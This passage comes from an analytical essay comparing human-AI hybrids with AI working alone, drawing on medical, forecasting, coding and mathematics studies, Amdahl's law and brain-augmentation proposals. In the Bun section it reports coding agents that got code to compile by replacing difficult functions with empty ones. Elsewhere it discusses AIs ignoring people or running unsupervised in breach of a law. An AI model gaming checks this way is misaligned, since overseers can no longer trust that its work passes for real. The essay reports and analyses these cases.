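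Human-AI teams don't automatically do better than AI alone on unfamiliar cases either. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, who gave teams cases unlike the AI's training data in three difficult tasks. The teams didn't beat the AI alone, even though people might be expected to help most on such cases. One reason may be that people and machines often rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns can lead them to the same judgments.

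### Doctors, patients and chatbots

Medicine has some of the clearest comparisons, because researchers can give the same written cases to doctors, an AI, and doctors using the AI. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, half with GPT-4 and half with only their usual reference materials. The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

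In a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, a clinician and an AI each gave an opinion, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored 82 to 85 percent with the AI, depending on who went first, and 75 percent without it. The AI alone scored about 90 percent. Working this way gave the clinicians much of the benefit that Goh's doctors had missed, but they still didn't outperform the AI alone.

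Members of the public fall even further short of what the AI achieves alone. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong. Given the full scenarios, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. The chatbot users often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from the chatbot's reply.

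The problem here was the link between person and machine, but a faster link wouldn't have fixed it, because the users already had time to type everything. They didn't know which details mattered. The chatbot's high score is also somewhat artificial, since real patients don't come with a neat written summary of their case. Until an AI can examine patients itself, a person has to notice symptoms such as a rash and report them.

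The best medical result for hybrids comes from combining separate diagnoses from doctors and AI models, with no conversation between them. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that merged them by a fixed procedure, using more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone because doctors and machines made systematically different errors, and when the AI models missed a diagnosis, a doctor often got it right.

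A 2025 study by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues compared mixed groups of doctors and AI models with both single AI models and groups of them. For the models and cases tested, adding doctors worked better than adding more models. The doctors never saw the AI's answers, so they couldn't wrongly overrule them or abandon a correct diagnosis because of them. But combining answers statistically can't produce an idea that no doctor or model contributed, and newer models may make fewer errors that doctors can correct.

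### Forecasts and software

Forecasting ought to suit hybrids, because no one can look up the answer in advance. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues built an AI system that searched the news and estimated the probabilities of future events. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. A perfect score is zero, and forecasting 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The AI scored 0.179, a crowd of human forecasters scored 0.149, and a weighted average of their forecasts scored 0.146.

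The hybrid was therefore much better than the AI alone and very slightly better than the people alone. That fits the pattern in the meta-analysis, since the people were still better than the AI. The human forecasts also came from a whole crowd, and a single forecaster would have contributed less.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI models with people on the same questions, found that elite human forecasters were still ahead of the best model. Extending the trend, it estimated that AI would catch up around the end of 2026, so the human advantage may not have lasted. Once AI catches up, including a human in a hybrid forecaster will need another justification, such as the human's errors being independent of the AI's.

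The best-known software trial compared programmers' work with and without AI, so it can't show whether a hybrid does better than AI alone. In 2025 the research group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR repeated the work with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which caused problems for the study.

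METR ran a small test of AI alone on 18 tasks from the same kind of project. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote code that passed the projects' tests on 38 percent of the tasks. None of that code was ready to use without changes, because it lacked things like documentation or adequate tests of its own. A programmer could have fixed much of it fairly quickly, so a hybrid that delivered finished work would easily have beaten that model alone. The human's contribution would mostly have been tidying up, which AI companies can train models to do.

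### Mathematics without a partner

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by what it calls an internal frontier model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

The manuscripts covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics.

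One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward such a proof for most of her career. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her first impressions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked another AI what one part of the proof established, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

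This comes close to demonstrating what an unconstrained AI can do. The AI didn't have to wait for a mathematician or, evidently, make itself understood by one. People chose the problems and, in most cases, wrote a single prompt. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check how much mathematical guidance the other prompts contained.

No mathematicians worked with the same model on the same list, so the release doesn't directly compare a hybrid with the same AI alone. It is better evidence about how hybrids using weaker AI compare with the strongest AI. Mathematicians with access to weaker AI had been free to work on these problems for years and hadn't solved them. That comparison is uneven too, because most of them probably weren't trying very hard on any given problem.

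More than 3,600 problems on the list also have no reported result from the model. OpenAI could give half of them to mathematicians working with the model and have the model retry the other half alone, with the same amount of extra computing. We would learn far more about hybrids from that experiment than from another hundred proofs.

### The people who tidied the proof

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest total length of cable that joins a group of towns. Their method takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades and had come extremely close. Moshkovitz had spent about two years on this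 problem too.

According to the paper, which Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (a model called 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers then carefully verified the work before simplifying and clarifying it.

The paper's human authors and AI contributor formed a loose hybrid, and whether it out-thought its AI depends on what we count as the task. The AI had nearly discovered the method before the people made their main contribution, but the people made the paper easier for others to trust and learn from. Moshkovitz's trouble with the Unique Games proof suggests that this is a real improvement.

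Nobody reported what happened when the model, or a second copy of it, did the checking and rewriting. The paper therefore offers some evidence on how a person with an AI compares with the same AI alone, but doesn't settle the question. It offers little evidence on how a person with an AI compares with a stronger AI, because the researchers used one of the best models available to the public.

### Twenty-four experts against Opus 5.5

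In *TasteVal*, the most careful recent comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure how well people and models choose experiments in AI research, separately from how well they write code. They created eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A director proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code.

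The director was one of 24 human experts in some runs, many of them with experience at leading AI companies or universities, and an AI model in others. Every director had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip and 120 hours overall. At least two experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the human standard.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. If the expert needed the full 40 hours to reach some score, a director 2.3 times as efficient would need about 17 hours. Because there were so few problems, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. The model cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

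In this report's terms, the expert and the coding AI were a loose hybrid, and Opus 5.5 and the coding AI were an AI system working alone. Both sides had the same coding AI, chip and time limits, and few other studies have controlled as many conditions.

The experts in TasteVal weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the hybrid lacked the model it was competing with. Opus 5.5 proved a better director than the experts, but TasteVal didn't test whether it would direct better with an expert's help.

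There are signs that an expert might help. The strongest human runs began by measuring how much the results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. A partner who only asked "Could that be luck?" might save many hours of following false leads, but a line in the model's instructions might do the same.

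Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how new their ideas were. Neither these nor the human submissions contained a component wholly absent from the published literature, so the experts' advantage was not originality.

The problems also had clear scores that the directors could check as they worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two older models fell by about half. The experts never tried that version, so we don't know whether they would have coped better than the models. TasteVal also starts after someone has chosen the research problem, and a good scientist may contribute most by making that choice.

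### What the tests leave out

Very few tests give both sides the same AI, the same computing power and the same time. The table compares the main ones.

| Test | Same AI on both sides? | Equal computing power? | Equal time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freestyle chess, 2005 | No | No | Yes |
| Doctors with GPT-4, 2024 | Yes | Not controlled | No |
| Public with chatbots, Oxford | Yes | Not controlled | No |
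| OpenAI's mathematics, 2026 | No hybrid took part | – | – |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026 | Same coder, different director | Yes, for experiments | Yes |

In the medical trials, the AI alone answered in seconds or minutes and then stopped. It could have used the rest of the doctor's time to reconsider its diagnosis or consult other copies of itself, so these trials probably overstate how well the hybrid would do against an unconstrained AI.

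Other features of these tests make hybrids look worse than they might be. Most participants had little practice with the AI, and many had never used it. An hour in a laboratory is not long enough to learn when a particular model tends to be wrong. Cramton and Stephen, by contrast, won at chess because they knew their programs' habits. In Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis, people recruited through online piecework sites gained less from AI than other participants, which suggests that the results also depend on who takes part.

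Nearly all the participants also used an ordinary screen and keyboard. No published study seems to have tested a tight hybrid on hard reasoning against the same AI working alone. Implant trials measure how fast a person can give a machine instructions, but not whether they would find a better proof together. There is therefore no experimental evidence that a direct link will make hybrids out-think machines, or that it can't.

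### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive like-for-like test would start with several hundred problems whose answers are easy to check, such as theorems that a proof checker can verify or programs with hidden tests. None of the answers should be in the AI's training data. The AI alone should solve only about half of the problems, because a hybrid can't improve on an AI that solves everything.

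The AI alone and a hybrid containing a fresh copy of the same AI would work separately on each problem. Both would have a week and the same number of chips. The AI alone could use its chips in any way, including to run many copies of itself. The hybrid's AI could keep working while its human partner slept. Both sides would start with the same documents, so that the hybrid couldn't win merely because the AI alone was missing one.

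The people should be specialists who have worked with that model for several months and have a record of who was right in earlier disagreements.

A third group would replace the person with a good model from another company. If the AI alone solves 50 percent of the problems, the hybrid solves 55 percent and the two models solve 57 percent, the person has helped, but less than a second model would have. If the two models instead solve only 51 percent, the person has probably contributed something that a second model can't easily replace.

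The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose 15 percent of all the problems are solved only by the hybrid and 10 percent only by the AI working alone, so the hybrid leads by five points. Researchers would need about 780 problems to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this lead at the usual level of statistical significance. If the lead were ten points and the two sides still differed on a quarter of the problems, about 190 problems would be enough.

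Wages for 780 problems would total about $3.7 million, assuming one 40-hour week per problem and the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allowed for their experts. That is a lot for a university department but very little for a leading AI company. A hundred specialists could finish in about eight weeks, and speed matters because a new model might appear before a slower experiment ended.

The researchers should also run the AI alone twice on every problem. Two identical runs often produce different results by chance, so a hybrid can easily look useful when its only advantage is a second try. They should record which problems the AI and the hybrid have each solved after an hour, a day and the full week, since either may lead early and the other catch up.

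An employer might prefer to hold spending equal. Jaffe and Sherburn price an hour on an H100 at $2.50, so a specialist's weekly wage would buy about 1,900 hours, enough to run 11 more chips all week. A hybrid that wins the like-for-like comparison could still lose to an AI with those extra chips.

Problems with checkable answers would leave out much of what people might be good at. A second version could use tasks such as planning a clinic or choosing which research question to pursue, and experts could judge the results without knowing who produced them. The researchers would have to decide beforehand whether the person may use private knowledge, such as what the clinic's patients complain about. If they allow it, a win for the hybrid might show only that it had better information.

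Researchers could test a tight hybrid by asking people who already have medical implants to work with the same AI, sometimes through the implant and sometimes through whatever other method they find fastest. They would then compare both sets of results with those of the AI alone. Today's implants are slower than a good typist, so there is little reason to expect a gain. The same design would work for any future device that could carry more information.

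## What waiting for a person costs

The skeptic's fourth premise was that a hybrid loses a lot of time waiting for the person. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If you drive for an hour to the airport and then fly for an hour, even an infinitely fast plane would only halve your travel time.

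### Amdahl's law for a hybrid

Suppose a fraction *h* of a project has to go at human speed, and an AI does the rest *s* times faster than a person would. Compared with a person doing everything, the hybrid's speed-up is:

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

The table applies this to a project that would take a person 2,000 hours, or about a working year, when the AI is 1,000 times faster.

| Share of the work at human speed | Person's time | AI's time | Speed-up |
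|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 200 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 |
| 1 percent | 20 hours | 2 hours | 91 |
| 0.1 percent | 2 hours | 2 hours | 500 |
| 0.01 percent | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 909 |
| None (AI alone) | None | 2 hours | 1,000 |

If an AI works 1,000 times as fast as a person, a hybrid that leaves only 1 percent of the work to the person takes 11 times as long as the AI alone. A faster AI hardly helps, because the hybrid's speed-up over a person working alone can never exceed 1/*h*, where *h* is the person's share of the work. Here that limit is 100. Making the AI ten times faster would raise the hybrid's speed-up only from 91 to 99, while the AI alone would go from 1,000 to 10,000.

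The formula includes the time a person spends working but not the time the AI spends waiting for them to start. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) mentions a software project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and could review a junior colleague's work about once a week. Even if each review took half an hour, a change might have waited for days.

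### Each step, each result or only the aim

How much time the hybrid loses depends on what the person has to approve. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five roles for the user:

- An operator directs every action.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the AI.
- A consultant supplies expertise and preferences when the AI asks for them.
- An approver steps in only when the AI fails or wants to do something risky.
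- An observer can watch the AI and switch it off, but nothing else.

Suppose the two-hour project in the table has 1,000 steps and produces 20 intermediate results. If the person spends a minute approving each step, that adds almost 17 hours, or about two working days. Spending 15 minutes on each result instead adds five hours. If the person spends half an hour agreeing on the aim and then leaves, the whole project takes two and a half hours.

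But someone who rarely checks may let mistakes build up. Liang points out in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) that an AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To keep that chance above 80 percent between checks, someone has to check every 22 steps. If the AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, every 223 steps is enough.

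In Liang's model, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task as long as a fixed share of the decisions needs a person. A better AI reduces that share, but a task twice as big still takes the person twice as long. Liang lists several ways this proportionality could fail. One decision near the start might settle thousands of later ones, automatic tests might do the checking, or the AI might learn what the person wants. A second AI could also do many of the checks.

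As people gain experience with coding agents, they seem to move from approving every step to intervening when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

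Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert led the AI to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Knowing the subject well therefore seems to let a person direct more work with each message.

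### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

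Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the code. Sumner made the two big decisions, which were to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. One copy would write some code, two others would look for mistakes, and another would correct them. Sumner monitored the work on most of the 11 days, usually changing the copies' instructions rather than the code they wrote, and made the final decision to adopt the new version.

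Cutting the time from a year to 11 days is a speed-up of about 33 times. By Amdahl's law, at most 3 percent of the original work can have been done at human speed. The three hours of planning were about 1 percent of the 11 days, and the agents could keep working while Sumner read their output.

The machines also caused plenty of delay. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so they could have written the million lines in the final change in about 13 hours. But they also had to fix about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling, and then run the tests repeatedly. A single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the computer crashed several times.

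Sumner's interventions probably saved more time than they took. About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began to interfere with each other's unsaved work. Later, some of them got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner had the instructions changed to stop both problems. Another copy of Claude might have noticed them too, but nobody ran the project without Sumner for comparison.

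This project was also unusually easy to supervise from a distance. Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks, so the agents could find out whether the new program behaved like the old one without asking anybody. Even so, 19 known faults got through. Someone designing a new program from scratch would have no old version to compare it with and would have to make many more decisions.

### Why tools might become agents

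In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that AI systems that act by themselves will displace those that only advise people. Gwern is responding to a proposal to make AI safe by building only "tool AIs", which supply information and leave people to approve and carry out every action. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route and leaves the driving to you.

Gwern's argument is partly economic. If a person accounts for half the delay in a stock-trading system, improving the algorithm can never make the system more than twice as fast. As the algorithm improves, the firm gains more by replacing the person, and may replace them even if the replacement is worse in other ways.

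Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. An agent can run the experiment that would teach it most, or spend longer on a hard question. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human Go games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results.

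Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to act like a tool by only giving advice, so it should do at least as well as the tool. This resembles the deferral argument, in which the AI can always ignore the person. Both arguments depend on the system using its extra option at the right times. Together they support an AI that can consult a person but doesn't have to, which would still be a hybrid whenever it did. Gwern's case is much stronger against requiring an AI to wait for people than against letting it ask them for help.

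The prediction that agents will displace tools also depends on several assumptions about competition:

- Customers or commanders reward speed enough to outweigh the extra mistakes.
- The people who choose an agent bear little of the damage when it goes wrong.
- At least some rivals are free to use agents, so the others have to follow.

These assumptions fit high-speed trading and some kinds of warfare well, but a family choosing a surgeon may not care whether an operation begins a millisecond sooner. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

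The prediction has held up so far. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. But in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, 73 percent of the actions agents took through the company's public interface appeared to involve a human in some way.

A hybrid could also out-think an AI and still lose customers to it, because a firm might accept slightly worse answers for a hundredth of the price.

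### Waiting for the world

Defenders of hybrids can reply that an AI working alone also has to wait. Cells take time to grow, concrete takes time to set, and the computers it needs may be in use. If those delays are long enough, the time spent waiting for a person hardly matters.

Suppose 20 percent of the original work consists of delays like these, which nobody can shorten. An AI that does everything else 1,000 times as fast as a person then finishes the whole job only 5.0 times as fast. A hybrid that leaves another 1 percent of the work to a person finishes it 4.7 times as fast, so it takes 5 percent longer than the AI alone. Without the delays, it would take 11 times as long as the AI.

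The person may add no delay if they can think while the work is waiting on something else. A chemist who needs two days to plan the next experiment loses no time if the current one takes three weeks, as long as the plan doesn't depend on the result. Liang similarly points out that clinical trials would still take years even if an AI designed the perfect drug in seconds.

This reply is good for medicine and construction but poor for mathematics. OpenAI's model needed about three hours of computing per mathematical result on average. Pausing for a day to consult a mathematician would have made a typical result take nine times as long.

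Other delays may also get shorter. Lee (2026) reports in *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* that the number of code changes Anthropic adopted each day grew from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. The system that stored the code became a bottleneck, so Anthropic replaced it. As engineers remove other delays, waiting for the person may become the longest one left, and a hybrid can't replace its person with a faster system and still be a hybrid.

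Scarce computing power helps the hybrid only if the limit is on the total amount of computing. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment, each director could use a chip for 40 hours and had 120 hours overall. A human director could therefore think for 80 hours without losing any time on the chip. If the chip had been available for all 120 hours, an AI working alone could have used it the whole time.

### Working while the person thinks

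The AI can also guess the person's answer and keep working while it waits. Suppose each answer takes ten minutes and the AI guesses correctly nine times out of ten. The average delay falls from ten minutes to about one, because the AI loses time only when it guesses wrong. But wrong guesses may waste a lot of computing. An AI 1,000 times faster than a person does about four weeks of human work in ten minutes, and must discard it all if the guess was wrong.

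It also can't act on a guess when the action can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic classified only 0.8 percent of agents' actions in its study as irreversible, so agents could do most of their current work provisionally. But nearly half of the actions in the study were in software engineering, where it is easy to restore an old version, unlike in surgery.

A delay matters less when other work can continue in parallel. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modeled two delays in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued, though this may be a slight underestimate. He also estimates that making researchers wait 14 days before using each new model in their work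 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The shorter wait matters more because it recurs and researchers can't work around it as easily.

An AI can do other work while it waits for a person, but that doesn't increase the number of questions the person can answer. If the AI asks a question every minute and the person needs ten minutes for each answer, 432 questions will be waiting at the end of an eight-hour day. The AI can continue by guessing the answers, but at these rates the backlog will keep growing.

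Software companies already have a milder version of this problem. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, explains that senior engineers could once read code faster than junior engineers could write it. AI agents write much faster than anyone reads. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey in which 45 percent of 377 engineers and managers named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in that answer.

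Slow reviewers may not be the only cause. A Harvard study of 718 firms by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, reported in Pipeline Mag, found that firms wrote about 30 percent more code after adopting AI agents but did not finish significantly more tasks. Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many corrections per submission, although the submissions had not grown longer. This suggests that the AI's drafts were often not good enough. If so, skipping the review would have saved time by letting mistakes through. The study didn't randomly assign firms to use AI, and stricter approval rules after outages might explain some of the effect.

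Letting machines do the reviewing is one way to shorten the queue. In Kerner's survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that the agents had written. That may work well, but it removes a chance for a person to contribute.

### One good decision

The most promising reply is that speed matters little when one good decision is worth more than many fast ones. An oil company that can afford only one well should wait a week for a geologist who knows where to drill. Sumner's decision to translate Bun all at once may have mattered more than any of the thousands of changes the agents made afterward.

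But the person's decision has to be better than the one the AI could make in the same time. The AI can spend the week comparing possible sites and then choose one, instead of using its speed to make a thousand hasty decisions.

In the wedding vows example, speed can make up for the AI's weaker judgment. When each chooses from 1,000 drafts, the couple's choice is 3.08 standard deviations better than the average draft, and the AI's is 2.59 better. With 10,000 drafts, the AI would also reach about 3.08, and it could probably write and judge the extra 9,000 much faster than the couple could read 1,000.

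This calculation assumes that the AI's judgment stays just as reliable when it has more drafts to choose from. If the AI has misunderstood what the couple want, producing more drafts may only help it find a better version of something they don't want. The AI also can't work out, just by working faster, a fact that nobody has told it, such as that the groom's father died last month.

A long wait is therefore worthwhile only when the AI couldn't do as well by trying more options. Even then, the AI should ask for the person's decision early and then work at full speed.

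### When every AI has to wait

Much of the AI's advantage comes from being unconstrained. Suppose a law required every AI to leave 1 percent of its work to a human supervisor. An AI 1,000 times faster than a person would then have a speed-up of 91, the same as the hybrid's in the table. If the hybrid's person improved the work while the rival's supervisor only signed off on it, the hybrid would win. But the hybrid would still lose a race against an AI that ignored the law.

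The temptation to ignore such a law would grow as AI improved. An organization that broke the law would finish 11 times as fast as one that obeyed it if AI were 1,000 times faster than a person, and about 100 times as fast if AI were 10,000 times faster. The law would therefore need to cover every serious competitor, and inspectors would need a way to detect AIs running unsupervised.

Requiring that people understand the AI's work could have a similar effect. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, warns that producing papers faster doesn't advance science unless checking keeps up. An unconstrained AI could discover a drug long before anyone else understood why it worked. But if regulators won't approve the drug until they understand the evidence, patients may wait as long for it as they would for a hybrid's discovery.

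Rules can also slow AI down without putting a person in charge of each step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before companies can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. The same wait would apply to a hybrid containing the new model, so the rule wouldn't favor hybrids directly. But it would give people more time to learn what the model does badly, which they would need to know to improve on its work.

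## Moving the thinking out of the skull

Most of the limits described so far belong to a living brain in a closed skull. Proposals for escaping them include growing extra brain tissue outside the head, gradually replacing the brain with devices, and copying it into a computer that would run it faster. Any of these might eventually produce a better thinker than today's humans. But a hybrid needs a living person, so it also matters how much of the thinking that person would still do.

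### Growing more brain

Biologists can turn stem cells into organoids, pea-sized clusters of neurons that develop a little like a brain. To enlarge someone's mind this way, they would have to grow a much bigger organoid outside the head, supply it with oxygen and food, and connect it to the brain through electrodes or living axons.

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) expresses the idea mathematically. If the natural brain has an information-processing capacity of Φ, adding organoids raises it to Φ + ΔΦ, and adding a BCI connected to a machine raises it to Φ + ΔΦ′. With good enough engineering, both ΔΦ and ΔΦ′ can grow without limit.

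Kitamura simply assumes that the capacities add, but they add only if the work divides well and the parts can exchange what they need. Ten people can peel potatoes about ten times as fast as one, but they can't write a sonnet ten times as fast.

Suppose a brain of capacity *C*₁ and some tissue of capacity *C*₂ share an amount of work *W*, and have to exchange *I* bits over a link that carries *B* bits per second. If they can't work while they communicate, the job takes:

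*W*/(*C*₁ + *C*₂) + *I*/*B*

If a brain could solve a problem alone in 100 minutes, adding equally capable tissue would cut the time to 50 minutes, provided the two never had to communicate. If they had to exchange 36,000 bits at ten bits per second, the exchange would add an hour, and they would finish ten minutes later than the brain alone. No amount of extra tissue could bring the total below that hour. A link carrying 1,000 bits per second would cut the exchange to 36 seconds.

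Extra tissue would therefore need a link more like the corpus callosum, which has about 200 million fibers. Distance would also matter, because a signal moving at the usual 3 to 6 meters per second would take 80 to 170 milliseconds to travel along half a meter of living axon. Wires are much faster, but Neuralink's implant has only about a thousand electrodes.

The nearest experiments have put human tissue inside animals' skulls. *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds*, by Cottier, describes one that Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford University published in September 2026. Mouse neurons normally outcompete human ones, which grow more slowly, so the researchers deleted a gene in mouse embryos to keep the cortex and hippocampus from forming, and placed four organoids of about 100,000 neurons each in the gap. Within a few months the organoids had grown to a total of about four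 million neurons, with axons reaching as far as the spinal column. The human neurons were active in coordinated patterns, but it is unclear how much they interacted with the mouse's own.

The mice's behavior fell between that of normal mice and that of mice with no cortex, according to a passage quoted by Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. The graft evidently made a difference, but it filled the place of a missing cortex rather than adding to a complete one. The Transmitter's *Human cortical organoids forge functional circuits in rat brains* describes a 2022 experiment that came closer to adding to a complete cortex, and reports that human organoids joined the circuits of rats' brains and influenced the rats' behavior.

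Neurons can also do simple tasks outside a head. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues grew about 800,000 neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The neurons' rallies got longer within minutes. They were playing against a computer, though, and nobody seems to have linked tissue like this to a person's brain.

Four million neurons is about one 20,000th of the number in a human brain. A much larger organoid would need its own blood supply and a long time to develop. Human cortical neurons take years to mature, according to The Transmitter's *In vivo veritas*, while mouse neurons take weeks. The new tissue would then have to learn something useful. Even if all this worked, it would think no faster than the brain it joined, and an entire second brain might add no more raw computing power than one chip.

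### Replacing it neuron by neuron

Devices could be faster than extra neurons. Chalmers describes nanotransfer, in which a tiny robot attaches to one neuron and learns how the neuron responds to its inputs. Once the robot can imitate the neuron well enough, it replaces it and either does the processing itself or sends it by radio to a computer. Robots replace the other neurons in the same way until none are left.

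At one neuron per second, replacing all 86 billion would take about 2,700 years. To finish in ten years, the robots would have to replace about 270 every second without disturbing the rest.

Engineers are a long way from this. Cochlear implants do the work of damaged cells in the ear, but not of the parts of the brain that reason. The closest thing to a replacement part for thinking comes from Theodore Berger's laboratory. In Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider mentions the laboratory's work as a sign that such hopes are becoming more realistic. In 2018 Robert Hampson, Berger and colleagues tested a memory device on people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. The device recorded one group of neurons, calculated how the next group should fire, and stimulated that pattern. The patients'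 scores on memory tests rose by about 35 percent. However, the device assisted a living hippocampus and couldn't have worked without one.

Replacing neurons with perfect copies wouldn't make anyone cleverer, because a device that exactly imitates a neuron is as slow as a neuron. The gain would come later, from speeding up the devices. But as long as some living neurons remain, the devices must often wait for them. By Amdahl's law, if living neurons account for a tenth of the time in a train of thought, even instantaneous devices could make it only ten times as fast. A person would therefore get most of the speed only after almost all the living neurons had been replaced.

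### Running a copy

Whole brain emulation would skip the partly biological stages. In the version many people expect first, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it thinly, and map every neuron and connection. They would then load the map into a computer model of how neurons behave.

Brain mapping has advanced quickly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues had mapped a similar piece of human cortex in 2024, producing 1,400 terabytes of data. A whole human brain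 has about 1.3 million times that volume, so the same method would produce nearly two billion terabytes.

Wiring alone isn't enough to emulate a brain, as the incomplete simulations of the roundworm show. An emulation of a particular person would also have to capture whatever in the synapses holds that person's memories.

An emulation would also need a large computer. Copying one particular brain may take more detail than matching the brain's performance, so suppose it took 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's range for matching performance, to run at the speed of a living brain. A one-gigawatt data center of H100s could then run one emulation at up to 700 times that speed. Running it ten thousand times as fast as a living brain, as in Bostrom's example, would take about 14 such data centers.

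A fast emulation would answer several of the skeptic's points. One copy of an AI writes about 20 times as fast as most people read, so an emulated mathematician running at 20 times human speed could keep up with it. But an emulation isn't a living person, so the pair would be an AI system with one component that began as a human brain, not a hybrid.

The emulation would also have to justify its computing power. Running it in real time would occupy 1,000 H100s, which could instead run many more copies of the AI. If the emulated mathematician had an insight that those copies lacked, she would be a good use of the chips. Otherwise the AI would do better without her, as it might have when she was alive.

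### The shrinking share

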